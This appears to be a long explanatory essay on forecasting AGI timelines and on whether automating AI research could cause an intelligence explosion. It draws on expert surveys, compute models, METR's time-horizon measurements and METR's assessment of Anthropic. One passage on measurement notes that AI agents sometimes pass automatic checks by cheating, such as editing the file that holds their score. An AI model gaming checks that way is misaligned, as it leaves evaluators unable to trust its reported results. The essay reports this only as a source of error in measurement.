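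Some respondents gave the year by which they thought the milestone had a given chance, such as 50 per cent, of being reached. Others gave the chance of reaching it within a given number of years. As Adamczewski explained in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), analysts then fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50 per cent. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 per cent. The mean is 40 per cent and the median is 20, so an analyst who uses the mean will probably report an earlier date than one who uses the median.

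The choice of milestone matters far more. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The first milestone is when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the second is when they could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The time needed for deployment, which is the explanation Sarma and colleagues give, can't account for the gap, because the survey asked when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone used them. Perhaps a question about occupations makes people picture a surgeon or a plumber, and the obstacles seem larger than they do for "every task".

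Sarma and colleagues report that even smaller changes in wording, such as framing the same milestone differently, can move the predicted date by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts found this sensitivity in early rounds, according to its methods *FAQ*, and has kept all the framings since so that its results stay comparable over time. The change between rounds is therefore more informative than any single date.

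In the newest round of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast dates were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence were 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the respondents had not seen any model released in 2025 or 2026. About 10 per cent of the 19,874 people it invited replied. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its respondents.

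Under a looser definition, some researchers think advanced AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. On that definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is too small to show much about the field, but few researchers are likely to think machines already do every task better than people.

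### Panels and forecasting platforms

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with members of the public for comparison. Surveying people monthly, rather than every year or two, makes it easier to see how opinion responds to a new model or a failed prediction.

It is hard to check later whether AI progress was "rapid", so the Forecasting Research Institute worded its question to ask panellists what the panel itself would say. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report at first presented this as a 23 per cent probability of the scenario. The institute later corrected it. The predicted share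 of panellists can differ widely from the probability of the scenario. Someone who expects about a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid whatever happens could answer 23 per cent while giving the scenario almost no chance.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, writes detailed conditions for deciding when an event has happened. Users enter a probability distribution over dates, which they can revise at any time, and the site combines these into a community forecast. It has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI, and the stronger one includes a test of robotic skill. Detailed conditions make the questions easier to settle, but they can also fail to match what people care about. For example, a system could do nearly all desk work and still not meet the conditions for the stronger form because it failed the robotics test.

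### Calculating from computing power

A model based on computing power needs an estimate of how much computation it takes to train AGI and of how fast the available amount is growing. Developers also find ways to get the same result from fewer calculations, so forecasters multiply the raw amount by these efficiency gains and call the product *effective compute*. If AGI needs R times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is

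T = ln R / ln g.

With tenfold growth each year, a requirement of 1,000 times today's level takes three years to meet, and a requirement of a million times takes six. A thousandfold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by only three years, as long as the growth continues.

The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Nobody in 2020 had a good way to measure how far AI was from human ability, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in the first billion seconds of life, or 32 years. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, was based on all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Most of the others were based on the computation needed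 to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She weighted these estimates and projected trends in spending, hardware prices and efficiency. This gave a median of about 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Her lowest and highest estimates differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Even with tenfold growth every year, the dates they imply would be 17 years apart, and growth would slow long before then because nobody could keep paying for it.

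Two years later Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Companies have since trained models with more than 10²⁵ calculations without reaching AGI, so the computation in one human childhood was not enough with their methods. The biological comparisons lost their importance mainly because AI systems became good enough at real work for researchers to measure them directly. Cotra now works at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that does this kind of measurement (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*).

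The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has combined the two approaches. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group explained in August 2026 that its original model still estimates how much effective compute this milestone requires, but uses METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete to make that estimate.

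### METR's time horizon

Those measurements are of the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts the same tasks. It usually succeeds more often on the short ones, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

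P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. As Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, METR also publishes horizons at 80 per cent success, which are much shorter. If k were 0.86, for example, the 80 per cent horizon would be a fifth of the 50 per cent one, so a system with a 16-hour horizon would be 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about three hours.

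The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system works on them. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in twenty minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces METR's time horizon estimates from about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or about 7.5 doublings at one every 4.7 months. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, using data going back to 2019, but more recent estimates are close to four.

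In May 2026, METR's tracker listed another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours". A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings from there to a month is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

This takes about 14 months if the doubling time is four months, and 24 months if it is seven. If we count from May 2026, AI systems would complete half of such month-long tasks by summer 2027 or spring 2028.

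METR has since published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, month-long tasks are another 2.1 doublings away. At that rate, models would reach them about seven months after November 2026, again in summer 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

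Reaching 80 per cent reliability takes another 2.3 doublings when k is 0.86, which adds 9 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

### Why the extrapolation may mislead

The starting point is uncertain because METR has few tasks that the best models fail, and it needs such tasks to find a model's limit. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, more than the number between 16 hours and a working month. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

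Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing three programmers on a single month-long task would take 500 hours of skilled work, or $50,000 at $100 an hour, and METR would need many such tasks. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates, and an error in those estimates would directly affect the calculated time horizon.

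Cheating also affects the result, because an AI agent can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task, for example by editing the file that holds its score. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, cheats three times and fails four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success, and 43 per cent if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. The same ten attempts therefore suggest a 50 per cent horizon longer than the task if cheating counts as success, and shorter than the task under the other two rules. The problem may grow if more capable models get better at finding flaws in the checks.

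The most serious doubt is whether the test tasks resemble real work. Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges. A program can score every task in the original set, the AI does not have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. An employee on a month-long project often has to find out what the client wants, and may learn in the third week that they had misunderstood. Witkin also argues that METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

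METR's newer tests partly support him. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and coding because a program can check the result. This is much harder for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about it.

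OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of real research tasks of two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of three hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

If the forecast starts from three hours instead of a week, a working month is 5.8 doublings away. Those doublings take 23 months at the faster rate and 41 at the slower one, which moves the date to about September 2028 or early 2030. Correcting a tenfold overstatement of today's ability therefore delays the forecast date by only a year or two, provided that ability at real work grows as fast as the scores on METR's tests.

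In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real tasks at OpenAI that agents complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But OpenAI's figures show faster progress at lower success rates. In March its agents succeeded on 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded on 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that level of reliability, task length at least doubled in seven months, unless the mix of tasks became easier. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon work reliably without supervision, but it is weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because four months is a short period and reliability may improve later than occasional success.

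The rate of doubling could also change. Sarma and colleagues say that a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause a slowdown. The use of AI in AI research speeds progress up, and according to Newsroom America, a METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### Comparing the current estimates

The table gives recent median dates and what each refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure comes from its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the Metaculus dates come from the site's question list in late July.

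| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Researchers in AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
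| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A weaker form of AGI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A stronger form, with robotics | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

The 2050 median covers only the cases in which most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's experts gave that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both views would put the chance of such agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so their unconditional median would be later.

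Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which he moved it forward from late 2029. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its August update. An automated coder is much less capable than AGI, so Kokotajlo and the institute's experts could in principle both be right, if AI that can replace software engineers arrives about two decades before AI that can outperform good professionals in every office job.

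People who expect AGI soon find such a gap very unlikely, because they think automated coders would speed up the research needed for everything else. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He argues that most AI research is patient engineering, in which people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI can already do much of this. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas but may not need to. The weak results on METR's judgement tests are a reason to doubt this, since somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Some of the disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone used the same definition. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same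 data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### What the date changes

If AGI arrives in mid-2028, the American administration that took office in January 2025 will still be in power. Many of the officials and company executives who would have to respond are already in their jobs, so it makes sense to focus on informing them and on the powers they already have. By 2040, American voters will have chosen a president three more times and the leading companies may be different. If AGI arrives then, it will matter more to build institutions and public understanding that outlast any one government.

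The date also affects which technical work is useful. An AGI built in 2028 would probably resemble today's language models, so researchers can test alignment methods on similar systems now. By 2040 developers may have moved to a different design. Some of today's methods would then be obsolete, but researchers would have had time to replace them.

Investments that mature slowly are the most sensitive to timelines. Suppose a foundation can fund either engineers who start safety work at once or doctoral students who finish in 2032. The students would do three times as much good as the engineers, but only if AGI arrives after they finish, while the engineers' work is useful in either case. The students are the better choice if the chance that AGI arrives after 2032 is more than one in three. If that chance is 60 per cent, they can be expected to do 1.8 times as much good as the engineers, and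 if it is 20 per cent, only 0.6 times as much. A foundation that trusts the Metaculus forecast for the stronger question, which has a median in late 2032, would fund the students, while one that expects automated coders in 2028 and AGI soon afterwards would fund the engineers.

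## How fast AI might improve once it does AI research

Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we would not know how long people would then have before superintelligence. That depends largely on how fast AI improves once AI systems do most AI research. Each improvement might make the next one come sooner, or AI might speed up research once, after which progress slows again because good ideas get harder to find.

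People sometimes measure takeoff speed differently. Bostrom uses clock time, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic measure in 2018. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore bring far faster growth than the world has ever seen.

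The two measures can give opposite results. If a company went from AGI to superintelligence in a week and kept the system secret for five years, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure, while world output would grow at its usual rate. Clock time is the better measure of the feedback from AI research, because that feedback changes capability before it changes the economy.

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes more confusion. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential or that needs no people at all. Under the loosest definition, a programmer asking a chatbot to fix training code is enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI capabilities grow ever faster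 even though the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. Fully automating research does not guarantee this, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, data and ways of using models, so the same chips support more capable AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

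They expect AI to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own staff at work to produce training data. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Chance together with the earlier loops | Possible growth in effective compute |
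|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | 65% | 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | A further 10⁵-fold, or 10¹⁴-fold using all the Sun's energy |

The percentages are judgements, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The figure for chip production is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Unless raw materials run short, the loop roughly sustains itself even if the robots never improve.

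If the software loop is too weak, AI progress could still take off later through chips. That would probably be less sudden and easier for outsiders to notice, because chip factories take a long time to build and are hard to hide. A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres, and most of the debate is about whether it would happen.

### When the software loop accelerates

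Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let S be all the research effort that people or machines have put in so far. Suppose that every doubling of S brings r doublings of A:

A = Sʳ.

To double A, researchers have to multiply S by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last.

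If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, they also supply more effort as they improve. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much work each month. The time for each doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. With r = 1.5, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 0.79, so each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. With r = 0.7, the ratio is 1.35, so each doubling takes about a third longer.

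Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months. This is midway between an eight-month doubling time for training efficiency, which leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and a doubling time of about four months based on the cost of running models, which also reflects cheaper hardware. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took six months. Ten doublings is roughly a thousandfold gain, which Davidson and colleagues equate with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

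| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

The first and last rows are the limits of a published range. Davidson and colleagues cite work by Davidson and Houlden that puts r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that run from 0.8 to 3.5 in different areas of software. In the Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Davidson compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and conclude that efficiency probably grows faster, so r is probably above 1. These estimates make acceleration plausible but rule out very little.

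Full automation would also shorten the first doubling, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human employees. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, all the times in the last column would be a sixth as long. With r = 1.5, a thousandfold gain would take a little over four months. With r = 0.7, it would take four and a half years, because the large initial boost would fade. Progress could therefore speed up suddenly just after automation with either value of r.

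The formula also can't hold indefinitely. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, it implies infinitely many doublings within about 29 months. Real software has limits, so r must eventually fall. If Davidson and colleagues are right that software could improve 10¹³-fold, there is room for about 43 doublings, enough to change the world several times over before the limit matters.

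### Whether experiments would hold research back

The derivation assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. But AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If a project consists of six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for results, AI that does the human work instantly makes the project two and a half times as fast. Adding more AI researchers would not make it any faster unless they could manage with fewer or smaller experiments.

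How much that matters depends on how well thinking can replace computing. A brilliant researcher might choose experiments so well that one does the job of ten. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is 0, each input is useless without a matching amount of the other, and higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily. Suppose that labour and experiments initially contribute equally to research. If the amount of experimental computing stays fixed, the standard formula gives these increases in research output:

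| σ | With 1,000 times as much labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 17-fold | 512-fold |
| 1.0 | 32-fold | No limit |

Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Historical estimates of r have a related weakness, because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. An estimate that attributes all the progress to the researchers will be too high for a world in which only labour grows.

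Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If an algorithm needs half as much computing to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. The number of experiments that can be run then grows along with the supply of labour, even on fixed hardware, and the ceilings in the table rise.

The reply is weaker if small experiments are poor guides to large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that algorithms for the main training stage improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. Many of the gains seem to appear only when a developer also uses more computing power. In the extreme case, which Cunningham and colleagues express as a formula, better algorithms stop helping beyond a certain point unless training runs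 also get bigger, so software progress on fixed hardware would then stop.

Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. If a leading model takes three months to train and has to be finished before it can help with the next one, a new generation can arrive at most every three months. Developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training or to make the next model better. A fourfold gain lets them train an equally good model in about three weeks or a better one in three months. They can also improve a finished model with further training and better tools, which takes much less time than training a new one.

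These objections seem strong enough to make an intelligence explosion over a weekend very unlikely, but they are weaker against one that takes a year or two.

### How much AI already helps

AI companies now use AI throughout their research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of this. Some observers think it is the start of the feedback loop that Good described. Others compare it to earlier tools, such as spreadsheets and modern programming languages, which made people more productive without leading to an intelligence explosion.

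Surveys show a clear upward trend in how much AI increases the value of technical work, but they are unreliable about the size of that trend. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Researchers at Anthropic reported about a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, but Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high.

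People can misjudge this badly, so a controlled experiment would be better. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. It started a larger experiment that August, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the ones who benefited least from it. METR (2026) concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit.

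The amount of code looks like a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer at the company merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what this might mean for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half has not sped up, a common economic model implies that total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Several of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes the additional lines are as useful as the old ones, but when code is easy to produce, people write it to test ideas they would once have rejected. A reader of Kwa's post said his own team could now test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

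Anthropic also rates how independently AI does the company's research. According to the September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figures also measure AI's share of tasks, which differs from its share of progress. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work, the remaining three quarters may still determine how fast the company advances.

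OpenAI's spending suggests that its researchers find AI useful. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher used almost no AI computing in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that researchers want the tools, though the chips that run them could have been used for experiments instead.

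AI has achieved less when working alone. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. Human programmers would have needed about $10,000 for a 4 per cent gain, but the AI models made only small contributions.

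*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches and leaves the rest to people. If that is right, each new model brings a burst of easy improvements followed by a slowdown. The analogy doesn't predict how much more the next agent will be able to do. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. So AI may also be gaining the judgement it has lacked.

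### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues use this kind of evidence to test whether acceleration would sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: how much software efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with software efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, because a small improvement then leads to a slightly larger one.

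They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For the first quantity, which plays the same role as r, they use 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, from the past relationship between training computation and index scores. The second is nearly unknown, so they calculate how large it has to be:

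1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 0.15.

Each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. If the true gain was only twofold, it is a little over 4 per cent. They conclude that the loop has not been strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

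The conclusion depends a good deal on r. If r is 1.5, the threshold falls from 15 to 10 per cent per point. If r is 1.9, the threshold falls to 8 per cent, which a fourfold gain would already exceed. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. The calculation is useful for organising the evidence, but it doesn't show that the threshold is far away.

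Even if the product passes 1, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing to zero would double overall efficiency, and any further gains would have to come from the other process. Some parts of the software can also improve only so far. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

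Acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks that a computer can check, including optimising its own code, and improve much more slowly at managing a hospital or judging a research plan. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely kind of acceleration in the near term. They add that a narrow system might discover a much better way for AI to learn, which would then improve all of AI's other abilities.

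### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

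METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

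The unreleased models matter to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on the report, thezvi explains that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this reading became much harder to defend when METR added newer internal models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

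In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure they had given a few months before. METR treats these poll answers as very weak evidence. The gap between a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could exist because experiments or decisions hold research back, or because people are poor at estimating their own productivity.

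A doubled pace is still some way from self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then helped no further, software would improve twice as fast for a while. But each improvement takes more work than the last, so the pace would gradually fall back towards what the growth in staff and chips would support without AI. It would stay high only if AI's contribution kept growing. People at Anthropic told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

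METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in the finding. Outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence means that the public has to rely on METR's judgement on the most important point.

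METR also compared Anthropic's models with the company's own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The results surprised some specialists. A year earlier, in a METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. METR's doubling is on a different scale, so it does not prove them wrong. But anyone who gave such figures because AI was not yet speeding up research should now raise them.

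### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* appeared a few weeks before METR's report. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argue that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and that governments should prepare before it begins.

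Much of the argument concerns the number of researchers. A few thousand people work on the most advanced AI today. Companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to 董's Chinese news report on the paper, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of r, a measure of the returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If such returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

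The derivation above gives a rough check. If the first doubling takes six months, the pace rises tenfold after about 19 months when r is 1.9, and after about four years when r is 1.2. A tenfold rise in a year and a half therefore requires an r near the top of the range or a faster start. Full automation could well provide the faster start, but only if additional researchers are useful without additional chips. Going from thousands of researchers to millions is a thousandfold increase in labour, which would increase research output between 2-fold and 32-fold, based on the earlier table.

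The paper treats an explosion as a serious possibility but acknowledges that it may not happen. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the researchers accept that hardware limits, the difficulty of fully automating research, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent one. They think the feedback could overcome these obstacles but describe the evidence as preliminary. The policy argument does not require an explosion to be likely. If there is a one in five chance that governments will have only months to respond to changes that would normally take years, it makes sense to prepare in advance.

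Several of the authors work for companies that benefit when people think their products are powerful, but the concern extends well beyond those companies. Lermen (2026) cites a study in which Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from universities and industry, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most urgent risks from AI. Their concern doesn't establish whether r is above 1, and researchers still disagree about whether an explosion is possible at all.

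### What would help to settle the question

Companies could supply some of the missing numbers from their own accounts. To estimate r, outsiders need to know how fast software efficiency and total research effort are growing, where effort includes staff, experiments and the computing that AI researchers use. If efficiency and effort both triple in a year, r is about 1. If efficiency rises fourfold but effort rises tenfold, r is only ln 4 / ln 10, or about 0.6, even though progress looks faster. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, which is the fastest-growing part of research effort.

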